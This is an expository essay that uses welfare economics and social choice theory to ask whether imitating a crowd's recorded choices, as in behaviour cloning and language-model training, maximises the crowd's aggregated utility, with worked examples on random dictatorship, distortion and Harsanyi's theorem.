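# Does imitating the average of many people serve their aggregated values?

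## Three ways to imitate a crowd, and what it means to serve its values

Imitating a crowd means choosing as its members choose. A system that does this reproduces the patterns in a record of human behaviour, such as votes, purchases or driving logs. Serving a crowd's aggregated values means estimating how good each outcome would be for each person, adding up the estimates, and choosing the outcome with the highest total. The two procedures would lead to the same decision if everybody wanted the same thing and never made mistakes. But people disagree, and imitation can then serve them badly as a group even when every recorded choice was sensible for the person who made it. Most of the tools for comparing the two procedures come from welfare economics and social choice theory, the study of how to combine many people's preferences into one decision.

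The question matters in practice because developers train language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, on the pooled behaviour of people who disagree. They first train a model to predict text that many people wrote, then adjust it using comparisons in which people mark the better of two answers. Lambert (2025) notes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that AI systems now supply some of these comparisons, though the proportion is unknown for the latest models.

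### Options, utilities and policies

An option is anything a chooser could pick, such as a candidate, a dish, a reply to a question, or a movement of a robot's arm. Utility is a number for how good an option is for one person. Utilities hold more information than a ranking does. Someone who ranks tea above coffee may care a great deal or hardly at all, and the gap between the two utilities measures this intensity of preference.

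An option with an uncertain result is judged by its expected utility, which is the sum of the utilities of its possible results, each multiplied by its probability. An even chance of a result worth 10 and a result worth 0 has an expected utility of 5. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in 1947 that anyone whose preferences over gambles meet four consistency conditions chooses as if they assigned utilities to results and maximised expected utility. Lambert doubts that real preferences meet the conditions, since they drift over time and are influenced by how a screen displays the alternatives. The theorem also leaves the zero point and unit of each person's scale open, so it gives no way to compare one person's 10 with another's. Anyone who adds utilities across people has to assume a common scale.

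A policy is a rule that gives, for each situation, the probability of taking each option. If a policy always takes the same option in the same situation, its probabilities are all 0 or 1. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, point out that a group could choose among probability distributions instead of single answers. Language models already vary their replies, and any single answer to a controversial question omits considerations that matter to somebody.

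The Pareto principle holds that if everyone prefers x to y, a collective ranking should place x above y. This is about the weakest demand one can make of a group decision, since it applies only when everyone agrees, so a method that violates it has a serious flaw.

### What "the average" can mean

Suppose 55 out of 100 drivers take the coast road and 45 take the hill road. A system that imitates them by frequency matching chooses each option as often as the drivers do, so it takes the coast road 55 per cent of the time.

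Standard imitation training aims to match frequencies, because the learner adjusts its policy to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Parekh, Nemlekar and Losey (2025), in *Towards Balanced Behavior Cloning from Imbalanced Datasets*, show that this is equivalent to minimising the Kullback–Leibler divergence (a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another) between the human policy and the learned one. In the road example, a policy that takes the coast road with probability q earns an average score of 0.55 ln q + 0.45 ln(1 − q), which peaks at −0.69 when q = 0.55. A policy that takes the coast road 99 per cent of the time scores −2.08, because it gives a tiny probability to a choice that 45 people made, and the logarithm of a tiny probability is a large negative number. In practice the match is imperfect. Parekh and colleagues prove that when every recorded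 action has equal weight, the learned policy leans towards the most frequent behaviours. A robot that has seen many demonstrations of opening a drawer and few of moving a slider may never learn to move the slider correctly.

A system that copies the most common choice always drives along the coast, and it would do the same if the split were 95 to 5. In elections this is the plurality rule, under which the candidate with the most first choices wins.

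Copying the mean choice makes sense only where choices are numbers, such as a price, a dose or a steering angle. This also has a standard training method, which penalizes a prediction by the square of its distance from each recorded choice. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, explains that the mean gives the lowest total penalty under this method, while the median does if the penalty is the distance itself. The mean can be a choice that nobody made. *Manipulate by Seeing* (2023) describes a test in which a robot had to push a block past an obstacle. Half of the 100 training demonstrations went left and half went right, and the robot trained with squared error pushed the block straight into the obstacle. *Imitating Human Behaviour with Diffusion Models* (2023) attributes the same fault to squared-error training in general. A mean that nobody chose can still be acceptable, though.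 If half the people in an office set the thermostat to 18 degrees and half to 24, then 21 may suit everyone tolerably well.

### The aggregate optimum and distortion

The benchmark for these methods is the aggregate optimum, the policy with the highest weighted sum of people's utilities. The economist John Harsanyi derived this weighted sum from the Pareto principle and expected utility. With equal weights, the aggregate optimum is also the policy with the highest average utility. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) adopt average utility over a population of users as the objective for language models.

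Reaching the optimum and matching people's behaviour are separate goals, and a learner can achieve either without the other. *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* (2025) makes this point about learning from good examples: copying the demonstrators' distribution of answers is one way to score as well as they do, but in some settings a learner can match their score and cannot match their distribution.

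One measure of a method's shortfall is the highest average utility any policy could achieve divided by the average utility the method achieves. A ratio of 1 means nothing is lost, and a ratio of 2 means people get half of what was available. A method's distortion is the largest value of this ratio across all the populations the method might face. Ariel Procaccia and Jeffrey Rosenschein introduced distortion in 2006 for voting rules, which use people's rankings of the options but not the strength of their preferences.

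*Distortion in Social Choice Problems* (Anshelevich, Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues, 2021) gives a small example of how much utility can be lost when only people's rankings are known. Half of a population prefers a to b and half prefers b to a. The rankings are tied, so suppose a wins. The people who prefer a might barely care, valuing both options at about 1/2, while the others value b at 1 and a at 0. Option a then has an average utility of about 1/4 and option b about 3/4, so b would have given the group three times as much utility. Distortion measures the worst case, so a high value is not an estimate of the typical loss.

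### A worked example

A town of 100 people has one free plot of land. It can build a swimming pool (A), a library (B), or a single building with a slightly smaller version of each (C). The residents' utilities are as follows.

| Option | 55 residents | 45 residents | Average utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 5.5 |
| B | 0 | 10 | 4.5 |
| C | 9 | 9 | 9 |

When asked to name one option, everyone names their favourite, so 55 people say A (the pool), 45 say B (the library), and nobody says C. Copying the most common choice builds the pool, for an average utility of 5.5. Frequency matching builds the pool with probability 0.55 and the library with probability 0.45, for an expected average utility of 0.55 × 5.5 + 0.45 × 4.5 = 5.05. C has the highest average utility, at 9, which is 1.64 times the result of copying the most common choice and 1.78 times the result of frequency matching. Copying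 the mean choice is impossible here because the options are not numbers.

Frequency matching violates the Pareto principle, because all 100 residents would prefer C. It gives a pool supporter an expected utility of 5.5 and a library supporter 4.5, while C guarantees both 9. Building the pool (A) doesn't violate the principle, since the 55 pool supporters prefer it to C. But they would lose only one point each by switching to C, while the other 45 residents would gain nine each, for a total of 405 points gained and 55 lost.

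Heitzig and Simmons (2010), in *Some chance for consensus*, built a voting method around a group like this one. Six of its ten members favour A, four favour B, and all regard C as almost as good as their favourite. If the group fails to agree, the method draws one ballot at random, so members have reason to settle on C rather than face a 60 to 40 gamble between A and B. Heitzig, Simmons and Constantino (2024), in *Fair group decisions via non-deterministic proportional consensus*, observe that drawing a ballot without the consensus stage (random dictatorship, which produces the same odds as frequency matching) gives voters no incentive to name a compromise, even one that is everybody's second choice. They treat factions with a shared compromise as the standard test case for group decisions, so the example is at least not an oddity, but how often such compromises exist outside examples is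 an empirical question.

This result depends on the combined building, C, being worth 9 to everybody. Suppose it is worth only 5. The residents name the same favourites as before, 55 for A and 45 for B, but now the pool is the aggregate optimum, and copying the most common choice selects it. Even the lottery, at 5.05, narrowly beats C. The favourites stay the same for any value of C below 10, but the best option changes at 5.5. A system that sees only the favourites therefore cannot tell whether copying the most common choice is ideal or loses over a third of the available utility.

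### Choices that waver

The example assumes that people pick their favourite without fail. Real people waver, most of all between options they like about equally. The usual way to describe this is the logistic choice model, also called the Bradley–Terry model. For one person with utilities u(x) and u(y), the probability of choosing x over y is

P(x over y) = 1 / (1 + exp(−b(u(x) − u(y))))

where b measures how consistently the person chooses. At b = 0 every choice is a coin toss. A pool supporter, who values A at 10 and C at 9, picks A over C 73 per cent of the time when b is 1 and more than 99 per cent of the time when b is 5. Between C and B, nine points apart, the same person at b = 1 picks B only about once in 8,000 tries.

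This kind of inconsistency is useful to an observer. A person who always picks A over C reveals only the order of their preferences, whereas one who picks A 73 per cent of the time reveals that b times the utility gap is 1, which says something about intensity. Gölz and colleagues note that enough repeated comparisons from one person would reveal all of that person's utilities, apart from the zero point. This no longer works in pooled data, where each comparison may come from a different person, but the data still contain some information about intensity. Suppose the town votes between A and C alone. If everyone always votes for the option they prefer, A wins by 55 to 45. If everyone chooses with b = 1, C wins about 60 per cent of the votes, because pool supporters often vote for C while library supporters almost never vote for A.

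### Values, beliefs and mistakes

People behave differently for three reasons, and the right response to a split depends on which reason caused it. In the earlier example, 55 drivers take the coast road and 45 take the hill road.

They may differ in their values. Some enjoy the sea and others the woods, and the best single road for the group depends on how much each side cares. Or they may all want a quick journey but differ in their beliefs, with 55 thinking the coast road is faster and 45 thinking the hill road is. One side is then wrong, and the best road for all 100 is whichever is really faster, which may well be the less popular one. Or they may all know both roads well and slightly prefer the coast road, but choose carelessly and sometimes make mistakes. In the logistic model, a 55 per cent share means that b times the utility gap is only about 0.2. The coast road is then best for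 everyone, and a frequency matcher repeats the mistake on 45 trips out of 100.

The record of trips is identical in all three cases. *Aggregation*, a Stanford textbook chapter, calls the general difficulty of inferring preferences from behaviour the inversion problem. Its example is a smart pantry that records a user taking crisps whenever they are on offer and infers a preference for crisps, although the user may prefer healthier food and give in to habit. The chapter also cites studies in which doctors' prescribing shifts over the day as they tire, so a system trained on all their decisions alike would learn the effects of fatigue as well as medical judgement. Strategic behaviour also makes values harder to infer. When a voter abandons a favourite because they believe too few others will support that candidate, the ballot misstates the voter's values.

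Most real records mix the three sources. Parekh and colleagues list the task, the constraints of the surroundings and skill among the things that shape how a person demonstrates a movement to a robot. Separating the sources requires evidence beyond the choices themselves. *Aggregation* proposes asking data labellers how confident they are in each label, modelling their fatigue and expertise, and letting them discuss a case before they judge it. These remedies mostly address mistakes. Distinguishing differences in values from differences in beliefs would also require asking people what they expect each option to lead to.

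## Why aggregated values are usually written as a weighted sum

The aggregate optimum is defined by a weighted sum of utilities, but a group could instead multiply its members' utilities or rank options by how the worst-off member fares. The classical utilitarians took addition for granted, and in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, Greaves finds no argument for it in Jeremy Bentham or John Stuart Mill. Harsanyi (1955) gave one in *Cardinal welfare, individualistic ethics, and interpersonal comparisons of utility*. Roughly, a group must use a weighted sum if its collective preferences are as consistent as a rational individual's and it is indifferent between two options whenever all its members are.

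### The theorem

Start with a list of possible outcomes and all the lotteries over them, where a lottery gives each outcome a probability. Each person ranks the lotteries, and so does a planner, whose ranking stands for society's. Mongin and Pivato (2018), in *Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty*, state the theorem in its modern form. Its core version has three assumptions:

1. Each person's ranking satisfies the expected utility axioms.
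2. The planner's ranking satisfies them too.
3. If every person is indifferent between two lotteries, so is the planner. This condition is called Pareto indifference.

Take any utility functions U₁, …, Uₙ for the n people, and W for the planner, whose expected values reproduce these rankings. Then there are numbers a₁, …, aₙ and b such that, for every lottery p,

W(p) = a₁U₁(p) + … + aₙUₙ(p) + b

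The constant b adds the same amount to every lottery, so it has no effect on the ranking.

The independence axiom of expected utility theory is disputed when applied to a whole society. Suppose lottery p is better than lottery q. Independence requires that a coin flip between p and any third lottery r is better than a coin flip between q and r, and the same for any other odds. Together with the other axioms, independence implies that the value of a lottery is its expected utility.

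The theorem also requires all the rankings to use the same probabilities, so it fails when people's beliefs differ. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (2023) applies the theorem to machine learning and points out that the weights must be the same in every state and under every policy. A household robot, for example, could not give one resident's preferences double weight in the kitchen and equal weight in the garden.

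### Why a sum follows

Epstein and Segal (1992) note in *Quadratic Social Welfare Functions* that Harsanyi's original proof was incomplete. Later authors repaired it. When the number of outcomes is finite, the argument needs only linear algebra.

Each person's utilities form a row of numbers, one for each outcome, and we add a row of ones underneath. The theorem is that the planner's row is a weighted sum of these rows. If it weren't, there would be a list of numbers, one for each outcome, that gives zero when multiplied entry by entry with any person's row and added up, zero with the row of ones, and something other than zero with the planner's row. Since the list adds up to zero, its positive entries have the same total as its negative entries with the signs dropped. Dividing every entry by that total turns the positive entries into the probabilities of one lottery and the negative entries,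 without their signs, into the probabilities of another. Every person has the same expected utility from both lotteries and is therefore indifferent between them, but the planner is not, which contradicts Pareto indifference.

A small version of the town's choice shows what goes wrong without a sum. Two residents have one plot of land, and this time the combined building is worth only 5 to each of them.

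| Option | Resident 1 | Resident 2 | Sum of utilities | Product of utilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pool | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Library | 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Combined building | 5 | 5 | 10 | 25 |
| Coin flip between pool and library | 5 (expected) | 5 (expected) | 10 | 0 or 25 |

Both residents are indifferent between the coin flip and the combined building, since each expects 5 from either. A planner who adds their utilities is also indifferent, because both options total 10. A planner who multiplies can score the coin flip in two ways. Multiplying the utilities in each outcome and then averaging gives 0, so the planner ranks the combined building, which scores 25, far above the coin flip. This breaks Pareto indifference, because both residents are indifferent. If the planner instead works out each resident's expected utility first and then multiplies, the coin flip also scores 25. That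 respects the residents' indifference but breaks independence, because a gamble between two prizes worth 0 is itself worth 25. Ranking options by the utility of the worst-off resident also breaks one of these two axioms, depending on whether the planner averages before or after finding the minimum.

### Signs, weights and units

Pareto indifference alone allows the weights to have any sign. A planner who ranks everything in the opposite order to the sum of utilities still satisfies it, because the planner is indifferent whenever everyone is. *Consistent Aggregation* deliberately adopts this weak condition so that if everyone is indifferent except a sociopath, the planner may prefer the opposite of what the sociopath prefers. To exclude negative weights, Mongin and Pivato add strict Pareto, which says that if nobody prefers y to x and at least one person prefers x to y, then the planner prefers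 x. All the weights can then be positive.

The weights need not be equal, and their size means little by itself. Multiplying one person's utilities by ten and dividing that person's weight by ten leaves the planner's ranking unchanged. "Equal weights" therefore has no definite meaning until the units of each person's utility are fixed. Even with fixed units, the planner's ranking doesn't determine the weights when two people have identical preferences, because weights of 1 and 1 produce the same ranking as 2 and 0.

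Harsanyi held that the weights can have an objective basis if enough is known about people, and otherwise depend on value judgements. His other argument for a sum, the impartial observer argument, aims directly at equal weights. An observer imagines having an equal chance of being each member of society, with that person's circumstances and preferences, and ranks policies accordingly. If the observer maximises expected utility, the result is the plain average of everyone's utilities. But the observer has to compare being one person under policy x with being another under policy y. Mongin and Pivato doubt that empathy can do this, because someone can imagine having some of Cleopatra's features but presumably not all of them. They also show that the average doesn't determine a ranking until the units of utility are fixed, which is the same gap as before.

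Records of people's choices do not determine which option has the higher total utility, because they do not show how strongly each person cares. Echenique and Valenzuela-Stookey (2024), in *Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis*, give an example with two groups of equal size choosing between a and b. In the first group 90 per cent favour a, and in the second 70 per cent favour b. Set the utility of b to 0 for everyone, and let a be worth 1 to those who favour it and −1 to those who do not. The first group's average utility for a is 0.8 and the second's is −0.4, so the sum is 0.4 and a wins. Suppose instead that the second group cares three times as much, so that a is worth 3 or −3 to its members. Everyone still makes the same choice, but the second group's average falls to −1.2, so the sum is −0.4 and b wins.

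In the logistic model, a person's inconsistent choices reveal only the utility gap between the options multiplied by the person's consistency, b. Someone who chooses option a 73 per cent of the time may have a strong preference but choose carelessly, or have a weak preference and choose carefully. To compare two people's utility gaps, an observer has to assume that both have the same b, which already involves comparing the strength of their preferences.

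Economists have also considered using the just-noticeable difference, the smallest improvement a person can detect, as a common unit. If Ann can distinguish twenty steps between two options and Ben only two, Ann's preference counts ten times as much. d'Aspremont (1985), in *Axioms for Social Welfare Orderings*, relates a well-known counterexample by Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa. Two voters disagree over two candidates, and each also ranks 98 candidates who are not available. One voter is discerning and places all 98 between the two real candidates, which makes 99 steps. The other sorts all the candidates by whether they are for or against a single issue, which makes one step. The discerning voter gets their way, though nothing suggests that they feel more strongly. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng has defended the method by arguing that people's thresholds for various feelings nearly coincide,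 and still favours a just perceivable increment of happiness as the unit in *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*. The counterexample is a weaker objection to that version, since the single-issue voter may feel many degrees of happiness about one issue while drawing only one distinction between candidates.

Another approach gives every person the same range, with 0 for their worst option and 1 for their best. Peitler and Schlag (2024), in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, derive this scale, with equal weights, by adding axioms to Harsanyi's, including one under which swapping preferences between people doesn't change the result. The result can depend heavily on which options set the range. In their example, there are five kindergarten children and two options. Under x, four of the children get 1,001 toys each and the fifth dies of an illness. Under y, the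 four get 1,000 toys each and the fifth is cured. If x and y alone set the range, x scores 1 for each of the four and 0 for the fifth, and it wins by 4 to 1. If the range also includes conceivable outcomes in which one of the other children dies, losing one toy barely lowers a child's score, and y wins by nearly 5 to 4. Even with the wider range, the method assumes that everyone's best and worst are equally far apart. In the example with two groups, it would remove the effect of the second group's stronger feelings and choose a in both cases.

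A planner who accepts all of Harsanyi's axioms must still judge how much different people's gains and losses matter. No system can infer that judgement from a list of choices, whether it imitates the choices or tries to maximise a sum.

### What a sum implies for mixing options

Wherever people disagree, frequency matching randomises. A planner who satisfies the expected utility axioms never gains by doing this. If a policy takes option x with probability q(x), its value is

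W(policy) = q(x₁)W(x₁) + q(x₂)W(x₂) + …

This is an average of the options' values, so it cannot exceed the highest value, and it equals the highest only when every option with a positive probability ties for first place. Frequency matching is therefore optimal only if all the options that people choose are equally good by the weighted sum and no other option is better. In a town split 55 to 45 between a pool and a library, the 45 would have to care more than the 55, by exactly enough to offset their smaller number, and no compromise could be better than either option.

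The argument works for any choice of weights, so uncertainty about them does not make randomising an improvement. A planner who is unsure which weights are right can average the weighted sums that the possible sets of weights produce. The average is another weighted sum, and it also has a best option.

Echenique and Valenzuela-Stookey reach a different conclusion by applying a Pareto condition to choice probabilities instead of preferences. If every agent is at least twice as likely to choose x as y, for example, the planner must be too, and the same goes for any other linear relation between choice probabilities that holds for every agent. An "agent" can be a person who wavers or a whole group whose members differ. They prove that a planner meets this condition if and only if the planner's probabilities are a weighted average of the agents' probabilities. This rule is random dictatorship,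 and when groups are weighted by size it is frequency matching. In the example with two groups, averaging 90 and 30 per cent means choosing option a 60 per cent of the time, whereas a planner who maximises the sum always chooses it. The maximiser breaks the condition because it never chooses option b, which both groups choose at least 10 per cent of the time.

This justifies imitation exactly, but the agreement it preserves is in how people behave. In the first group, 90 per cent want a and 10 per cent want b, but there may be nobody who wants b to be chosen one time in ten. The condition can even conflict with what everyone wants. It rules out the town's combined building when that is worth 9 to everybody, because nobody names it as their favourite.

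Echenique and Valenzuela-Stookey make a better argument, based on the problem of units. They note that a planner who maximises a sum on the wrong scale can do arbitrarily badly, whereas a weighted average of people's choices that gives every group some weight always achieves at least a fixed fraction of the best possible welfare. This is a reason to randomise when the planner doesn't know how strong people's preferences are and wants protection against the worst case, but it doesn't make the lottery the best option for any given set of utilities.

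### Whether the sum is a sum of welfare

Harsanyi believed his theorem vindicated utilitarianism, the view that the best outcome is the one with the greatest total well-being. The economists Amartya Sen and John Weymark objected that the numbers in the theorem represent preferences over gambles, and that nothing in it connects those numbers to well-being.

Mongin and Pivato explain the objection with money. Suppose someone prefers an even chance of $1,000 or nothing to a certain $500. In expected utility theory, this means that U(1,000) − U(500) is larger than U(500) − U(0). The inequality only restates the person's choice between the gamble and the sure thing, and doesn't show that the second $500 adds more satisfaction than the first. The cube of U, or its exponential, ranks all lotteries in the same order as U. Those versions can't be averaged over probabilities as U can. This makes U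 convenient, but it doesn't settle whether U measures how well the person's life goes.

The difference can change how the options rank. In the example of the two residents where the combined building is worth 5 to each, Harsanyi's sum is 10 for all three buildings. But if each person's well-being is the square root of their utility, total well-being is about 3.2 for the pool or the library and about 4.5 for the combined building, so a utilitarian who measures well-being this way prefers the combined building.

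Sen held that "there is no obligation to talk about V-values only", where V-values are the expected utility numbers. Harsanyi replied that Sen's terminology would have planners maximise a sum of these numbers while disguising that they were utilitarians. Greaves thinks the two disagreed about language. Greaves argues, tentatively, that before decision theory the word "well-being" had no settled meaning for claims about how much better one life is than another for the person living it, such as "twice as much better", as opposed to claims that it is simply better. Greaves compares this to asking whether a cube-shaped package that is twice as big needs a door twice as wide, which has no answer until we specify whether "twice as big" refers to edge length, face area or volume. On this view, Harsanyi gave a vague word one of its permissible meanings, and the utilitarian formula is right under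 that meaning.

Greaves accepts a separate criticism, that the theorem yields only a weighted sum, while utilitarianism needs equal weights. Mongin and Pivato take a middle position on the main dispute. They observe that Sen's argument shows that expected utility might fail to measure welfare, but some critics write as if he had shown that it does fail. Several later sets of axioms would justify using expected utility to measure welfare, and each set has to be judged separately. Greaves's argument seems enough to show that Harsanyi didn't blunder, but it is less helpful to a system's designers, who still have to decide whether a person's willingness to gamble is a good measure of how much that person stands to gain or lose.

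The result about mixing holds whichever side is right, because it depends only on the planner's own ranking satisfying the expected utility axioms, not on what the individual utilities measure. A critic who defends randomising as the better policy has to argue against that assumption.

### A fair chance for each person

In 1967, the economist Peter Diamond objected to applying the independence axiom to society's preferences. Suppose two people, A and B, have equal claims to a single good that cannot be divided. One policy gives it to A, and the other tosses a coin to decide who gets it. If society is indifferent between A having the good and B having it, independence makes the two policies equally good, since one of the two people ends up with the good either way. Many people would say that the coin toss is better because it gives B a chance. Epstein and Segal recall the trial of Holmes,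 a seaman who helped force passengers out of an overloaded longboat after a shipwreck in 1841. The judge declared that the victims should have been picked by lot, because lots put people with equal rights on an equal footing and guard against partiality.

One difficulty for Diamond's view is knowing when to stop tossing the coin. If it is right to toss now, it should be right to toss again after A has won, since the choice between A and B is the same as before. The tossing would then never end, and nobody would receive the good. Epstein and Segal answer that the two claims are no longer equal after the first toss, because B has had a fair chance and lost.

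They show with an example what this answer requires. Two people need one indivisible unit of health, worth 10 to whoever gets it, and there are two units of money to share. One unit of money is worth 2 to a person and two units are worth 3. The planner multiplies expected utilities, and the best plan is to toss a coin for the health and give each person one unit of money. Person 1 wins the toss. If the planner now applies the product rule again, sticking to the plan scores 12 × 2 = 24 and giving both units of money to the loser scores 10 × 3 = 30, so the planner abandons the plan. To keep to it, the planner must also count what each person would have had if the coin had landed the other way. The rule becomes u₁u₂ + 12u₁ + 2u₂, which gives 172 for the plan and 156 for the alternative. The planner can therefore be consistent, but only if its present judgement depends on outcomes that can no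 longer happen. Someone who thinks that only the remaining consequences matter will find this hard to accept.

In 1975 Harsanyi rejected the idea that lotteries make an allocation fairer. He argued that they would be superfluous in any case, because accidents of birth and life history already distribute talents and misfortunes at random, and he asked why a bureaucratic lottery should be any fairer than this natural one. Hardly anybody would want a government to reshuffle people's genes by lot, for instance. Epstein and Segal agree about the genes, since their axiom calls for a lottery only when the alternatives are socially tied, and the alternatives may no longer be tied after one random draw, natural or artificial.

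That restriction to ties limits how far Diamond's case supports imitation. Echenique and Valenzuela-Stookey cite it in favour of averaging people's choices, and with two people and equal claims the two approaches agree on a fair coin. They differ as soon as one side is larger. Epstein and Segal prove that a planner who prefers lotteries between tied alternatives, and who treats a 30–70 lottery between them as no better or worse than a 70–30 one, must use a quadratic function of expected utilities. One such function multiplies the expected utilities of every pair of people and adds up the products. In a town where the pool and the library are each worth 10 to their own supporters and 0 to everyone else, and no compromise exists, this function ranks a coin toss above either building when 50 residents support each. With 51 supporters for the pool and 49 for the library, it already selects the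 pool with certainty. At 55 to 45, building the pool for certain scores 148,500, against 126,225 for frequency matching.

A stronger concern for each individual does lead to frequency matching. Multiply the expected utilities of all 100 residents together. If the pool has probability q, the logarithm of this product is

55 ln(10q) + 45 ln(10(1 − q))

and it is highest at q = 0.55. Apart from a constant and a factor of 100, this is the same expression that standard imitation training maximises. An imitator that matches frequencies therefore behaves like a planner who refuses to leave anyone without a chance, provided that each person values only their own favourite. Add a combined building worth 9 to everybody, and the two come apart again. The planner who multiplies builds it, and the imitator goes on drawing lots between the pool and the library. The product also depends on where each person's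 zero lies, which the expected utility axioms leave open, so the match is less natural than it looks.

### Weaker axioms

Real planners and real people meet Harsanyi's axioms only roughly, and recent papers examine how closely a weighted sum still fits the planner's utility. Nascimento (2025), in *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation*, relaxes the Pareto condition. When everyone finds x at least as good as y, the planner may still prefer y, but by at most ε on the planner's utility scale. Nascimento proves that the planner's utility then differs from some weighted sum of individual utilities by at most ε/2 at every option. The planner therefore loses at most ε in utility if an adviser maximises that sum instead. Small departures from the Pareto condition thus leave the planner's rule close to a weighted sum. The result still assumes that the planner satisfies the expected utility axioms,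 so mixing still brings no gain.

Other work drops the assumption that people can always compare two options. In *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk*, Kurata and Nakamura (2026) give each person a set of utility functions. The person ranks one lottery above another only when all the functions in the set agree, and otherwise reserves judgement. Earlier research had shown that, under the ordinary Pareto principle, every utility function the planner uses must be a weighted sum of functions drawn from the individuals' sets, but the planner could still ignore some of the individuals' functions. To prevent that, Kurata and Nakamura add the condition that if nobody thinks x is at least as good as y, the planner must not think so either. The planner's set must then include a weighted sum for every combination of the individuals' functions, provided that everyone ranks at least one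 pair of outcomes the same way.

Imitation is a little easier to defend if the planner has two utility functions, one that gives the pool 10 and the library 0, and one that gives the pool 0 and the library 10. The planner then can't rank either building above the other, or rank any lottery between them above or below either building, so frequency matching is as defensible as any other choice. But a combined building worth 9 on both functions would still beat the 55–45 lottery, which is worth 5.5 on one and 4.5 on the other.

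## Matching how often people choose each option

A system that perfectly matches how often people choose each option behaves as if it picked one member of the population at random and did whatever that person would choose. This voting rule, called random dictatorship, has unusual virtues, but it can leave everyone worse off than they need to be.

### From frequencies to a random draw

In the town where 55 of the 100 residents want a pool and 45 want a library, suppose each resident writes their choice on a slip of paper and puts it in a hat. A blind draw then picks the pool with probability 55/100. A frequency matcher builds the pool with the same probability, because 55/100 is the share of residents who choose it. The same reasoning applies to every option in every situation, so the draw and the frequency matcher give each resident the same expected utility.

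Matching how often people choose each option is like picking one recorded choice at random and copying it. If people's choices vary from one occasion to the next, this copies careless choices along with considered ones. And if the record holds ten times as many choices from one person as from another, that person's choices are ten times as likely to be copied.

A frequency matcher in effect lets a new randomly drawn person decide each situation, while a literal random dictator is one randomly drawn person who decides all of them. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) shows that each person's expected welfare is the same under both when welfare is an average over separate questions. Expected welfare can differ between the two when one decision changes the value of the next.

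### Gibbard's theorem

In 1973 the philosopher Allan Gibbard proved a limit on voting rules that use no randomness, which the economist Mark Satterthwaite also found. If such a rule lets each of three or more candidates win under some set of votes and never rewards a dishonest ballot, then one fixed voter decides every election. *Mechanisms that Play a Game, not Toss a Coin* (Walsh, 2023) describes randomness as a way around this result and cites a 1977 theorem by Gibbard on how much randomness can help.

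The 1977 theorem covers rules that take each voter's ranking of at least three options, without ties, and return a probability for each option. Voters may hold any ranking. Random dictatorship is then the only kind of rule with both of these properties:

1. Strategy-proofness: no voter can raise their expected utility by submitting a false ranking, whatever the other voters submit and whatever utilities lie behind the true ranking.
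2. Ex post efficiency: the rule never gives a positive probability to an option that everyone ranks below some other option.

Each voter's chance of being drawn must be fixed before anyone votes, and these chances are equal if the rule treats all voters alike. The theorem holds only with at least three options, because a majority vote between two options also has both properties.

Random dictatorship gives people no reason to misreport their favourite, because a ballot matters only if it is drawn, and the person who cast it then wants their true favourite to win. It also never picks an option that everybody ranks below another, because the winner is always somebody's favourite.

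Other rules reward dishonest voting. Suppose 40 residents want a pool, 35 want a library, and 25 want a playground but would take the library over the pool. If the option with the most votes wins, the playground's supporters do better by voting for the library, which then beats the pool by 60 to 40. Under random dictatorship, the same switch would replace a 25 per cent chance of a playground with an extra 25 per cent chance of a library, which they like less.

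How well this protection works depends on where the record comes from. Drivers who took the coast road last year were not trying to influence a machine that would later copy them, so they had no reason to misrepresent their preferences. People paid to compare a chatbot's answers know their choices will shape it, and some may care about the result.

### The loss before the draw

Gibbard's efficiency condition applies to each possible result separately. The pool and the library both pass, because 55 residents like the pool best and 45 like the library best. But a lottery can meet this condition even when everyone would rather have some other option for certain. In the town, all 100 residents prefer the combined building to the lottery, and frequency matching loses 44 per cent of the available utility.

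Economists say that random dictatorship is efficient ex post, judged by the outcomes, but not ex ante, judged by what people expect before the draw. Nobody would object beforehand to replacing the lottery with the combined building, but once the draw is made, at least one group has its favourite and would object to any change.

Gibbard's theorem implies that this loss is unavoidable for any rule that uses only rankings and is both strategy-proof and ex post efficient. Such a rule must be a random dictatorship, which never selects a building that nobody ranks first.

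### How the loss grows with the number of options

The classical worst-case analysis assumes that each person's utilities add up to 1 and that everyone always names their true favourite. Under these assumptions, random dictatorship has distortion of order m^(3/2) with m options, according to earlier work cited in *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* (Alipour and Goyal, 2026). No rule without randomness can guarantee distortion below order m². With 100 options, ignoring constant factors, the distortion is 1,000 for random dictatorship and at least 10,000 for rules without randomness.

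Alipour and Goyal study people whose choices waver. They let utilities run from 0 to 1 and extend the logistic choice model to m options, so that a person names option x with a probability proportional to exp(b·u(x)), where b measures consistency as before. They prove that the distortion of random dictatorship is then at most m·exp(b). Since exp(b·u(x)) always lies between 1 and exp(b), each person names the best option with a probability of at least 1/(m·exp(b)), and random dictatorship therefore selects it at least that often.

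Their lower bound comes from a population with a shared compromise, much like the town. Each of m − 1 equal-sized groups has its own favourite option, worth 1 to its members and 0 to everyone else. All the groups value the remaining option, the compromise, at 1 − ε, just below their favourites. As people become more consistent, they stop naming the compromise. The lottery then selects some group's favourite, which has an average utility of only 1/(m − 1), compared with 1 − ε for the compromise. The ratio approaches (1 − ε)(m − 1). Alipour and Goyal state the bound as (1 − ε)m, which is nearly the same when there are many options.

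With ten groups, eleven options and a compromise worth 0.9, perfectly consistent people would get 0.1 from the lottery, one ninth of the compromise's value. Less consistent people do better. At b = 10, a person picks their favourite over the compromise only 73 per cent of the time, so the lottery selects the compromise on 27 per cent of draws, and the compromise is worth 2.9 times as much as the lottery instead of 9 times. At b = 50, where people are more consistent, it is worth 8.5 times as much. People occasionally choose the compromise by "mistake" because they like it nearly as much as their favourite, and an imitator that copies these mistakes passes on some of the benefit.

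Alipour and Goyal also prove that some voting rules that use people's full rankings have a worst-case loss that does not grow with m. Much of the loss therefore comes from recording only people's first choices.

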